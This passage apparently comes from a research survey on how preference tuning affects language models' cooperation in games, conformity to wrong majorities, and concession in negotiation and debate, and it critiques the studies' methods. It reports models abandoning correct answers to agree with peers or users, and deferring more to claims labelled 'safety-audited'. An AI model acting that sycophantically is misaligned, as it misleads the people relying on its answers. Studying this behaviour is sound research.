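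Some changes to the prompt had little effect on cooperation. When the researchers raised the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000, cooperation after defection rose from 2% to 4%. It is hard to predict which details of a prompt will matter, which is a reason to test several wordings.

The paper sometimes calls GPT-4o a base model because it was the starting point for the paper's own fine-tuning, but OpenAI had already tuned GPT-4o with human feedback. The experiment included no untuned model, so it cannot show whether preference tuning made GPT-4o more or less sensitive to wording.

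### A two-by-two design

An experiment needs at least four conditions to separate the effect of tuning the weights from the effect of the prompt. It should test both the base model and the tuned model with plain text and with the chat template. The instructions, payoffs and history of play should be identical in all four conditions. The cooperation rates below are invented for illustration.

| | Plain text | Chat template |
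|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 60% |
| Tuned model | 62% | 85% |

Changing the weights adds 7 points when both models get plain text and 25 when both get the chat template. The usual comparison, with each model in its customary format, gives a larger difference of 85 − 55 = 30 points because it also changes the format.

The 30 points can therefore be divided in two ways. Changing the weights first and the format second gives 7 + 23, while changing the format first gives 5 + 25. The divisions differ because the template shifts the tuned model by 23 points and the base model by only 5, and this 18-point difference is the interaction between weights and format. The 25 is the most relevant figure for how tuning affects an assistant in ordinary use. An account of whether tuning changed the model's behaviour in general should report both the 7 and the 25, since their average of 16 would describe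 neither format.

Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating a simple difference, because all four rates contribute sampling error. With 100 independent decisions in each condition, the 95% interval around the 18 points runs from about 0 to 36. With 1,000 in each, it narrows to about 12 to 24. Successive rounds of one game are not independent, so 1,000 rounds provide less information than 1,000 independent decisions.

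Two of the four conditions use a prompt format that is unusual for the model. A base model may have seen few or no examples of the template's markers, and a tuned model may continue a plain-text prompt instead of answering it, as Llama-3-8B did in the lens experiment. Researchers should report how often each condition produced a usable answer. The March study of human play included both formats, but it tested the models' predictions, not their own moves.

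A single cooperation rate in each condition would also miss a change like GPT-4o's, which affected only one of three decisions. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking each model for its first move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. The five resulting probabilities describe how the model responds to a partner, including in situations that self-play might never produce.

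### Assigned motives and stated goals

Many experiments give the model a character or a goal, which can change its play without changing its weights. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested how far GPT-3.5 would follow such assignments. They described cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish characters, such as a "ruthless equities trader", and added a control. Each simulated participant played a dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma against partners with different strategies. The experiment produced 32,400 observations from 450 simulated participants.

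The altruistic and cooperative characters gave and cooperated the most, followed by the control and then the selfish and competitive characters. The altruistic and cooperative characters also responded to what their opponents did. The model could evidently play roughly in line with a described motive, but the data convincingly supported only three of Phelps and Russell's ten hypotheses, and the results varied somewhat among three versions of GPT-3.5.

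The control condition matters most for a study of tuning because it measures the model's default, meaning how it plays when the prompt assigns no motive. GPT-3.5 cooperated less when given a selfish role than in the control, so tuning had not removed its ability to play selfishly, but it could still have changed the default. If a tuned model defects when a researcher gives it the role of a selfish trader, that is weak evidence of how it plays by default.

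Rewording the instructions can change cooperation even without giving the model a character. Phelps and Russell also describe an experiment by Lorè and Heydari that kept the game the same but changed the story around it. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated at the maximum rate when the story was a chat between two friends, and at the minimum rate when it was a meeting of chief executives, an environmental conference or a talk between rivals for a promotion.

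Pal and colleagues added one sentence at a time to a neutral prompt that called the options L and R. Without an added sentence, all five models always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. When the researchers added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated under some conditions. "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally.

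The neutral prompt already defined the final reward as the total number of points, so the extra sentence gave the models no new information about the payoffs. It also did not clearly make them better at earning points. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o cooperated until someone defected. Against such a partner, constant defection earns 14 points over ten rounds with these payoffs, compared with 30 for constant cooperation. The three models may have taken the extra sentence as a cue to compete.

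Adding facts to the instructions can also change play. When Pal and colleagues replaced "several rounds" with a stated probability that the game would end after each round, Llama became much less forgiving. It played the same way whether that probability was 1% or 50%, so it was apparently responding to the new sentence, not the number. If a base model and a tuned model receive game descriptions that differ even in such details, a difference in their cooperation could come from the tuning or the wording.

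### Written reasoning and the form of the answer

Asking a model for its reasoning can also change the result. Llama-3-70B, for example, always cooperated when it answered in one word and always defected after step-by-step reasoning. A fair comparison of base and tuned models has to give both the same request and check that both comply. If the base model writes only a move, the experiment compares an answer given without reasoning to one given after it.

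The effect of asking for reasons also varies by task. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) explains this by dividing a decision into two stages. A model first has to represent the task correctly, including who knows what and how the payoffs arise, and then reason within that representation. A general instruction to think step by step helps only with the second stage, so a model can reason carefully about a game it has misunderstood.

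Kong and colleagues tested this by using four recent models to simulate three experiments and comparing the results with human data. In a purchasing game and a crowdfunding game, where players had to draw conclusions from what others did, the models matched people well only when the prompt both explained the experimental design and guided the reasoning. In a simpler task about consumer demand, explaining the design was enough. None of these tasks was a social dilemma, and matching people is a different goal from playing well, but the distinction between the two stages applies to any game.

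More specific requests for reasoning can improve coordination. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues found that language models did well in the prisoner's dilemma but poorly in games that require coordination, such as the battle of the sexes. Kong and colleagues note that coordination improved when the prompt encouraged the models to predict the other player's actions before choosing their own.

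The answer format can also influence the choice. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, GPT-4o had to answer with numbers separated by vertical bars, where 1 meant cooperate and 0 meant defect. The prompt gave two sample answers, one beginning with 1, 1, 0 and the other with 0, 1, 1. The sequence 1, 1, 0 means cooperating first, returning cooperation and punishing defection, which is exactly how GPT-4o played with the refined prompt.

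In one condition, the researchers also told GPT-4o to act as a purely self-interested participant. It cooperated 66% of the time as first mover, 100% after the other player cooperated and 34% after the other player defected. A model that copied the first sample two thirds of the time and the second sample one third of the time would produce almost the same averages. The results for individual payoff sets fit this pattern less closely, so GPT-4o must have given other answers too. With the original instructions, it mostly answered 1, 1, 1, which matches neither sample. Copying is therefore only a possible explanation, which the researchers could easily test by changing the samples.

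Researchers also have to discard answers that break a strict format. In one study, they limited GPT-4o's answers to 20 characters, which left no room for written reasoning, and excluded the 3.2% that broke the format. Excluding so few answers can change an overall rate by only about 3 points, but a base model may break the format far more often. Suppose that 30% of its answers are unusable and that 60% of the rest are cooperative. The true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, depending on what the model would have chosen in the discarded cases.

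### Whether the model understands the game

GPT-4o also played strangely as a self-interested participant. After the other player defected, it cooperated 34% of the time, compared with 2% with the ordinary refined prompt. A selfish player should never do this, because the second mover loses points by cooperating at that stage in every payoff set and has no later round in which to recover them. Whether GPT-4o copied a sample or misread the payoffs, it would be wrong to interpret this cooperation as kindness.

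The trust game prompt in the paper's appendix has contradictory rules. Player B is supposed to have no choice to make if player A chooses LEFT, but the prompt lists separate payoffs for two choices by B after LEFT. If the researchers used this wording, the high rates of trust and return in that game are difficult to interpret.

Even when the rules are clear, a model's failure to think ahead can be mistaken for goodwill. Pal and colleagues told their five models in advance that each game would last exactly ten rounds. Defecting always gives the higher payoff in the last round, because the partner can't retaliate, but only GPT-5 defected then. The other four cooperated to the end, either because they valued the partner's payoff or because they did not take the known ending into account.

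Questions about the rules, such as those Fontana and colleagues asked before their games, catch some of these failures. Researchers can also include a game in which one option gives both players more, whatever the other player does, so selfish and generous players should both choose it. A base model that chooses it only half the time has probably not understood the game, and its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma should not serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of tuning.

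### Why a base model needs a different prompt

Giving the base model the tuned model's instructions word for word keeps the prompt constant, but the base model may continue them with more instructions, a second scenario or a researcher's comments on the design instead of a move. Even if it writes a move, that may only be a prediction of what a participant in such a document would do.

Phelps and Russell report an early result that fits this concern. The economist John Horton told versions of GPT-3 to care only about fairness, total payoffs or their own payoff. The newer versions changed their choices accordingly, but the instructions had no effect on the older ones. Ignoring an instruction to be selfish does not make an older model more generous than a newer one that follows it. The newer versions may have differed from the older ones in several ways, so the result does not isolate the effect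 of tuning.

Researchers often solve the problem with few-shot prompts, which place several completed examples before the real question. The examples show that a move should come next and in what form. But they also contain moves, and a base model is good at continuing patterns. If three of four examples end in cooperation, a model that only repeats actions in proportion to the examples would cooperate 75% of the time, whatever the payoffs. Reversing the examples, so that three of the four end in defection, would lower its rate to 25%. A model that based its choices only on the payoffs would cooperate at the same rate in both cases, so comparing the two versions shows how much the model copies.

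Examples with equal numbers of each action, in random order and with varying labels, reduce this bias but can still influence play. For instance, if the moves in them bear no relation to the payoffs, the model may infer that payoffs don't matter. Examples from an unrelated task don't suggest a way to play, but they make it easier for the model to misunderstand the game. Researchers should give the tuned model the same examples, in both plain text and the chat template. The comparison then measures how tuning changes play after those examples. The assistant may play differently when a user gives it only instructions.

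## Group pressure on factual questions, before and after tuning

Games give models strategic reasons to copy other agents, but factual questions can test for conformity without those reasons. In 2024, researchers in Cambridge and Sheffield asked base and tuned versions of four models factual questions after a scripted group had unanimously given a wrong answer. In all four families, the tuned version followed the group less often than the base version, which is the opposite of what we would expect if preference tuning made models conformist. This is an early result, though, and a base model may follow the group only because it copies text repeated in its prompt.

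### Asch's line experiment

The test goes back to the psychologist Solomon Asch. In 1951 he seated one real participant with seven actors and asked each in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that the actors all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 trials. In those trials, the 50 participants gave a wrong answer about 32% of the time, even though they could plainly see the right one, and some did so in 11 of the 12. Three actors were enough to produce the full effect.

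Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people yield because they take others' answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which they yield to be accepted or to avoid conflict. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) points out that much of the research on language models uses questions with correct answers and so examines only informational influence.

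### Four base models and their tuned versions

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, replaced Asch's lines with written questions. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in both base and developer-tuned versions. They first asked each question on its own, then put it into the transcript of an experiment in which one to nine earlier participants had all chosen the same wrong answer, and asked the model to answer next.

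The factual test used only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. The conformity level is the share of these questions on which the model then adopts the majority's answer. Switching to some other wrong answer does not count.

Zhu and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of four model families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Tuning lowered the conformity level in all four. The drop was large in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and small in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions conformed little to begin with.

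The models also conformed more when they were less sure of their answers. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option when it answered alone. Confidence was higher on questions where the model never gave in than on those where it gave in at least once. Conformity was also higher on harder subjects. In the tuned Llama 3, the correlation between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects was −0.78. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) likewise reports that models weigh others' answers fairly rationally when the evidence is clear and rely on them too much when it is not.

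Models also conformed more when the participants spoke naturally ("I think it is Kings") than when they gave a bare answer ("Kings"). Confident wording increased conformity, while hesitant wording lowered it in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. The comparison of base and tuned versions used only bare answers, so the gap between them could be different in ordinary conversation.

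### Copying text or deferring to a group

In these transcripts, several participants choose B in turn before the model answers. A base model is likely to continue the pattern with another B, whatever the question was. The InternLM2 base model in *CoopShift* may also have been continuing a pattern. If tuned models are less prone to continuing patterns, they would score lower on conformity even if tuning had no effect on how much they defer to others.

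Zhu and colleagues found some evidence of copying in a tuned Llama 3. When the model conformed, its attention (the weight a model puts on each part of the prompt) was concentrated on the repeated answers. They replaced the list of answers with one sentence saying that all earlier participants had chosen B. This kept the information that the group was unanimous but gave the answer only once, and conformity fell substantially. Comparing base and tuned versions with this one-sentence summary would show how much of the gap between them comes from repetition.

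Repetition is probably not the whole explanation. In a side experiment on sycophancy, where a user suggested a wrong answer only once, the Llama 3 base model went along with it 63% of the time and the tuned version 25%.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested the copying explanation directly on six small tuned models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw six inserted lines and answered again. In the main condition, every line asserted the wrong answer that the model had rated most likely. The table shows how often the models abandoned a correct answer.

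| Inserted text | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same lines from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when no speaker was named, and adding numbered people made it slightly weaker. The rate was still 67.7% when the unattributed lines appeared in a corrupted log file, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the model taking them as the user's own opinion. Researchers who tested only prompts with numbered people would therefore attribute to a group an effect that the assertion produces by itself.

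The models' answers also depended on what the lines claimed and where they were said to come from. Rewording each line hardly changed the result, but asserting an option that did not exist brought the rate down to 15.2%. Lines introduced as a random string had much less effect than lines attributed to a person or a database. The tuned models seem to have treated a repeated claim as evidence rather than copying it blindly, even when it came from no one in particular. Hu and Qu tested no base models, which might be swayed more by repetition and less by who is speaking.

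### Lucky guesses and stubbornness

Keeping only initially correct answers is meant to ensure that the model knew the answer, but some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest. For every three wrong guesses there is one lucky one. If the model's accuracy is a, lucky guesses therefore make up

(1 − a) / (3a)

of its correct answers. This is 12% when accuracy is 74% and 33% when accuracy is 50%.

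There is little reason to stick to a guess when others disagree. If a base model answers fewer questions correctly than its tuned version, for instance because it handles the prompt format badly, a larger share of its correct answers will be guesses, so it will look more conformist. The two versions are also tested on different questions, because each is tested only on those it answered correctly. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both versions answer correctly with similar confidence.

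Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured how much guessing contributes to conformity in 23 tuned models. Four peers who agreed on a wrong answer overturned 22.8% of the models' correct answers on MMLU. The four peers overturned 14.7% of the answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it, which it was more likely to have known, and 73.4% of the rest. Guessing therefore inflates conformity rates considerably but does not account for all conformity.

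Models again conformed more on harder subjects. Averaged over the 23 models, the correlation between accuracy and conformity across MMLU subjects was −0.92. Contrary to the earlier finding about confident wording, peers who expressed great certainty were less persuasive in this newer set of models than peers who just stated an answer.

Low conformity is also not always a good sign. A model that ignored everyone would score perfectly when the group is wrong but would never learn from a group that is right. Hussain and Nielbo measured both resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right. The five prompts they tried that asked for an immediate answer raised resistance only while lowering receptivity. The strongest published prompt among them, which tells the model to reflect on its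 answer, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptivity by 15.3.

Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering improved resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer.

Tuning could involve the same trade-off. Zhu and colleagues removed the factual questions that a model had first answered wrongly, so their experiment doesn't show whether the tuned versions were better at recognising when the majority was wrong or just less likely to change any answer.

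### SFT or preference tuning?

The released tuned versions of all four models had gone through more than one stage of post-training, so the result does not show the effect of preference tuning alone. SFT could have caused the whole drop in conformity, and preference tuning could even have partly reversed it. The result is still evidence that post-training as a whole did not make these models more conformist on factual questions.

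*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares training stages, but it doesn't measure group pressure, because no model saw another's answers. The researchers asked models for one-word answers and checked how often they gave the answer most common among other models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after SFT, the largest increase at any training stage. Part of this increase comes from learning to answer at all, since the researchers sampled the base models as plain text.

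Later stages can reverse an effect of SFT. When asked to pick a word, the OLMo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts. The rate rose to 14% after SFT, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

Giving the same answer as other models is different from giving in to them, and the same training could increase one and reduce the other. Researchers could use the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints to test whether SFT also causes most of the change under group pressure. They would need to ask each checkpoint the same questions, with both right and wrong majorities, and include a version of the prompt that states the group's answer only once.

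### One dissenting ally

In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut participants' errors from about 32% to 5.5%. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found no such effect in twelve tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models faced seven scripted participants on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, and answered without written reasoning. They conformed 13.3% of the time when all seven were wrong and 14.1% when one of the seven was right, a difference well within chance.

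Small and large models differ in a way the average does not show. The table gives conformity on the eight tasks where the researchers varied the number of allies.

| Participants who gave the right answer | Models up to 4B parameters | 7B to 14B | 27B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 of 7 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 of 7 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 of 7 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
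| 4 of 7 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Large models conformed a little less with each added ally. Smaller ones kept giving the wrong answer until it was nearly outnumbered. For a person, one ally shows that it is acceptable to disagree. One dissenter among seven would have little effect on a model that responds to how often each answer appears, so the smaller models' results fit Hu and Qu's account better than one based on social pressure.

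Hussain and Nielbo did find that one correct dissenter helped, lowering conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Their groups had four peers instead of seven, so the dissenter made up a larger share of the answers, and all their models had at least 14 billion parameters. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

Conformity rates depend heavily on the experiment. The twelve models conformed with seven participants 13.3% of the time, while Hu and Qu's six models conformed with six numbered people 57.4% of the time. Hu and Qu used smaller models, showed them their earlier answers and pushed the wrong option that each model found most plausible. Comparing a base model from one experiment with a tuned model from another would therefore show very little about the effect of tuning.

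### Who the peers are

Soffer and colleagues also told the models which group they belonged to and labelled each participant by group. They used three pairs of groups: "Blue" and "Green", which had no further meaning; AI systems and humans; and the model's own family and GPT models. Without labels, conformity was 13.3%.

| Labels | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
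|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed their own group somewhat more and the other group much less, except that the drop for human majorities was small. Neither that drop nor the rise for the model's own family was statistically significant.

Group labels could make a correct ally counterproductive. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the one participant with the right answer came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of label. These effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering, which also halved conformity without labels to 6.7%.

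Soffer and colleagues argue that preference tuning is a poor explanation for this pattern. Raters reward a model for pleasing the person it is answering, not other participants in the conversation. A general tendency to please also wouldn't explain why a model would resist a group because it is called Green. And if tuning taught models to agree with people, human majorities should have had the most influence, but AI majorities had more. They think it more likely that models learned group loyalty from human writing.

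This argument is reasonable but not decisive. A habit of agreeing with users could still carry over to peers, whose answers arrive in the same format. The human majority was also the only outside group that the models did not clearly discount. Soffer and colleagues say this could come from training that rewards deference to people, but the models may instead have assumed that unlabelled participants were human. Testing the base versions with the same labels would help, since a preference for one's own group that comes from human writing should already appear in them.

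A source's expertise may influence models more than whether it is human. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models followed answers attributed to human experts more than those attributed to friends or other language models. The paper suggests that instruction and preference tuning reward such deference, but it does not test this. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, an unverified claim in the prompt that a wrong majority was safety-aligned or safety-audited raised conformity to 19.6%, even when the model had no label of its own.

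### Frontier models and plausible answers

Most of these experiments used small or older models. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026) tested six current ones: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou asked a few questions many times instead of many questions once, which let them measure how a group changes the probability of each answer.

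The researchers used ten sentences, each with a missing word. Each model first filled each blank 100 times. For a sentence about the destruction of a rainforest, GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word was "relentless". The researchers then had each model choose among its most frequent word, an alternative and two unrelated words. It did this 100 times alone and 100 times after other participants had all chosen the alternative. The table shows how much more often, on average, the models chose the alternative with ten participants than alone.

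| Alternative to the model's favourite word | Increase |
|---|---|
| Another word the model had often used itself | 49 points |
| An unused word with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| An unused word with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For another of the model's own words, the increase ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even one participant produced an average increase of 22 points, and ten had little more effect than five.

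These models therefore conformed mostly to answers they already treated as plausible. None of the six moved by more than 2 points towards a word with a very different meaning. Conforming to a plausible answer is the most defensible form of informational influence, because several words can fit a blank and agreeing with others about the best one need not be a mistake. Many of Asch's participants, by contrast, went along with an answer they could see was wrong.

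Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this, and ten sentences are little evidence for predicting whether it would work.

### Trust and doubt over several rounds

Agents that work together have usually interacted before. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) studies the effect of this history with BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions that mostly require reasoning. Six scripted agents answer before the model does. In the simplest test, they give a wrong answer to a single question. In the Trust test, they answer several earlier questions correctly and then get the last one wrong. The Doubt test reverses this pattern, with wrong answers to the earlier questions and a correct answer to the last.

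The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong in each test.

| Model | Single question | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but in the Doubt test the group is right about the last question, so a model that abandons a correct answer there is disagreeing with the group. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 91.2% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. Copying cannot explain this, because the right answer appeared six times just before the model's turn. The model may have discounted the other agents' answers because they had been wrong before. But the measure counts every wrong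 answer, so the longer prompt could have caused some of the errors.

Qwen2 7B usually copied the group in all three tests, whatever the group's record. The 72B version lost about 30% of its correct answers in each test, so size matters within this family.

Llama 3 70B was more easily swayed by a wrong group if the group had been right in earlier rounds. It lost 14.7% of its correct answers when there was no history, 33.9% after one earlier round and 44.4% after five. Trusting agents that have been right before is sensible, but a test in which only the final answer is misleading penalizes it. Still, agents working in a team may fail to challenge a reliable partner's rare mistake.

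Weng and colleagues suspect that the models differ so much because of their training data and alignment methods, but they couldn't check because developers had published too little about either. Even Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which come from the same developer, differ sharply at similar sizes, so a general conclusion about tuned models would be misleading.

In open conversation, an agent's instructions can also cause some of its conformity. In the discussions in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with dissenting views were given the goal of fitting in. Removing that goal lowered conformity by about 14 points on average across eight models. Removing a sentence that told them the others seemed supportive lowered it by only about 3. GPT-4o conformed 86.9% of the time with both the goal and the sentence and 66.1% with neither, so most of its conformity did not depend on being told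 to fit in.

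## Concession in negotiation and debate between agents

Agents that bargain or debate exchange offers and arguments as well as answers, so they can have good reasons to change position. Several recent papers attribute agents' tendency to settle too easily or abandon correct answers to RLHF. Their experiments show that tuned models give way to one another, sometimes with a large drop in accuracy. But these experiments compare prompts, message formats and released models, not stages of training, so they cannot show that preference tuning is the cause.

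### Bargaining over two goods

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had two copies of the same model divide 100 units each of two goods, A and B. In their main example, the first agent values a unit of A at 2 points and a unit of B at 1, and the second agent values them in reverse. Each knows only its own values. Each agent gets 200 points if the first takes all of A and the second takes all of B, but only 150 if they split both goods evenly. The researchers measured efficiency as the agents' total points divided by the highest possible total, so an even split scores 300/400, or 75%.

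Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 negotiations with each of two tuned models in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents talked freely, with the general goal of negotiating "a division you both find acceptable". In the second, they had to send offers and acceptances in a fixed format. The third added a program that checked each message against the rules before delivering it. The table gives the average efficiency of the deals they recorded.

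| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% | 82.8% |

The averages for free conversation are close to what they would be if every deal were an even split. Albayaydh and Zhao interpret them as signs of premature concession and of anchoring on fairness, meaning that agents settle on an even split because it sounds fair. They do not report how many deals were even splits, or how often or how early agents conceded. They designed their checking program to flag any offer that was worse for its sender than the sender's previous one, but they do not report how many offers it flagged. The few deals they quote from the transcripts, such as 60 units of A and 40 of B, were close to even but not exactly even.

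Efficiency also cannot measure concession. In the main example, if the first agent gets x units of A and y units of B, the two agents' total is 300 + x − y. Very different deals can therefore have the same efficiency:

| Deal | First agent's points | Second agent's points | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of both goods | 150 | 150 | 75% |
| First agent then gives up 20 units of B for 20 of A | 170 | 170 | 85% |
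| First agent instead gives up 20 units of B for nothing | 130 | 190 | 80% |
| First agent gives up everything | 0 | 300 | 75% |

Efficiency is the same whether an agent gives up everything or holds out for half. It even rises when an agent gives away some of the less valued good for nothing, although that agent loses 20 points. To detect concession, researchers would need to report each agent's points separately. They would also need an opponent that makes the same offers to every model, since two equally soft bargainers may reach a fair deal.

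### The RLHF hypothesis and simpler explanations

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that RLHF makes models agreeable, which leads them to concede too soon. Their sample code passes each agent its counterpart's offers as user messages, so habits learned with users could carry over to negotiations with other agents.

The experiments do not test this suggestion, because both models are tuned and the three conditions change only the instructions and the handling of messages. In their limitations, Albayaydh and Zhao call the explanation a plausible hypothesis that their experiments do not directly test, and they say that telling sycophantic concession apart from poor reasoning would take a separate study.

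The instructions alone could explain many of the near-even deals, since an agent asked to find a division that both sides accept is doing as told when it proposes an even split. Imposing a message format raised Scout's efficiency by 7 points without changing its weights or any agreeableness that tuning had built into them.

A limit on negotiation length gives agents another reason to settle. Suppose an agent has an offer worth 120 points and could hold out for 150, but sees a 25% chance that time will run out and leave it with nothing. Holding out is worth 112.5 points on average, so even a selfish agent should accept. The sample code stops after eight turns for each agent and scores a failed negotiation as 0. An agent that knows about such a limit may concede for purely strategic reasons.

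Weak bargaining skill is also a possible cause, because an agent has to work out from the offers which good its counterpart values more. In the paper's auction experiment, the best strategy was to bid one's true value, which was 90. Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once. Its bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged less than a point below 90. Errors in both directions suggest imprecision more than a habit of conceding.

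Finally, two copies of one model may apply the same standard of fairness. If both would open by proposing an even split, they can agree without either conceding anything.

### Sycophancy in debate

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Developers hope the models will catch each other's mistakes. Yao, Shang and colleagues studied how sycophancy interferes with this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025). They define sycophancy as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's assigned task, such as when a debater abandons a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one.

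Yao and colleagues ran five-round debates between tuned models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on exam questions from MMLU-Pro and everyday reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA. Each cell below lists, in order, the accuracy of the best single model, the accuracy after debate, and the "disagreement collapse rate".

| Debaters | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5%, 66.6%, 62.7% | 85.5%, 83.6%, 81.7% |
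| Two Llama | 62.9%, 62.0%, 62.1% | 85.0%, 83.7%, 86.4% |
| One Qwen, one Llama | 66.5%, 65.8%, 55.3% | 85.5%, 81.0%, 80.4% |
| Three Qwen | 66.5%, 72.1%, 31.7% | 85.5%, 85.6%, 43.4% |
| Three Llama | 62.9%, 65.2%, 36.6% | 85.0%, 84.5%, 49.4% |

The collapse rate is the share of debates that did not end with everyone agreeing on the right answer, counting only debates that began with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. It overstates how often correct agents gave way, because it also counts debates in which they held firm and the disagreement continued. Debates between two agents barely improved accuracy or slightly lowered it, while debate among three copies of Qwen raised it by more than 5 points on MMLU-Pro.

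Pairing different models did not solve the problem either. On both sets of questions, a mixed pair had a slightly lower collapse rate than two copies of either model, but it was the least accurate pair on CommonsenseQA. So shared knowledge between copies cannot be the only reason debates fail.

To connect the failures with sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how far each debater echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, these ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often debaters abandoned correct answers. But GPT-5-mini's instructions described changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy. A debater that often changed its answer would therefore tend to score high on both measures, so the correlation is weak evidence that sycophancy caused the failures.

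The researchers also varied sycophancy directly, using system prompts at eight levels that ranged from a "troublemaker" that thinks independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if accuracy suffers. For two Qwen debaters on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged from 82.0 to 83.9% over 45 combinations and was lowest when both were peacemakers. The largest accuracy range in any setting was 5.9 points, for a Llama and a Qwen debater on MMLU-Pro. With so many combinations, chance alone would create some gap between the best and worst. Several of the best combinations paired a troublemaker with a peacemaker, perhaps because a debater that never yields cannot correct its own mistakes.

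These results show the effect of telling a model to be agreeable, not how much preference tuning had already made it so. Even in the debates without such prompts, each model was told to use the other agents' solutions "as additional advice", which may encourage it to yield.

A prompt that researchers call sycophantic does not necessarily tell a debater to concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes one that tells a debater to validate the other party and avoid contradicting it, so that the other party adopts the debater's position.

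### Answers lost and answers recovered

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured how often debaters with correct answers gave them up, and compared debate with revising alone. Each group consisted of ten copies of a small tuned model. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and reasoning of the other nine during two rounds of revision. In the control condition, each copy saw only its own previous answer. In both conditions, the ten copies voted on the group's answer.

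| Model and questions | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Group accuracy, debate | Group accuracy, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, arithmetic | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
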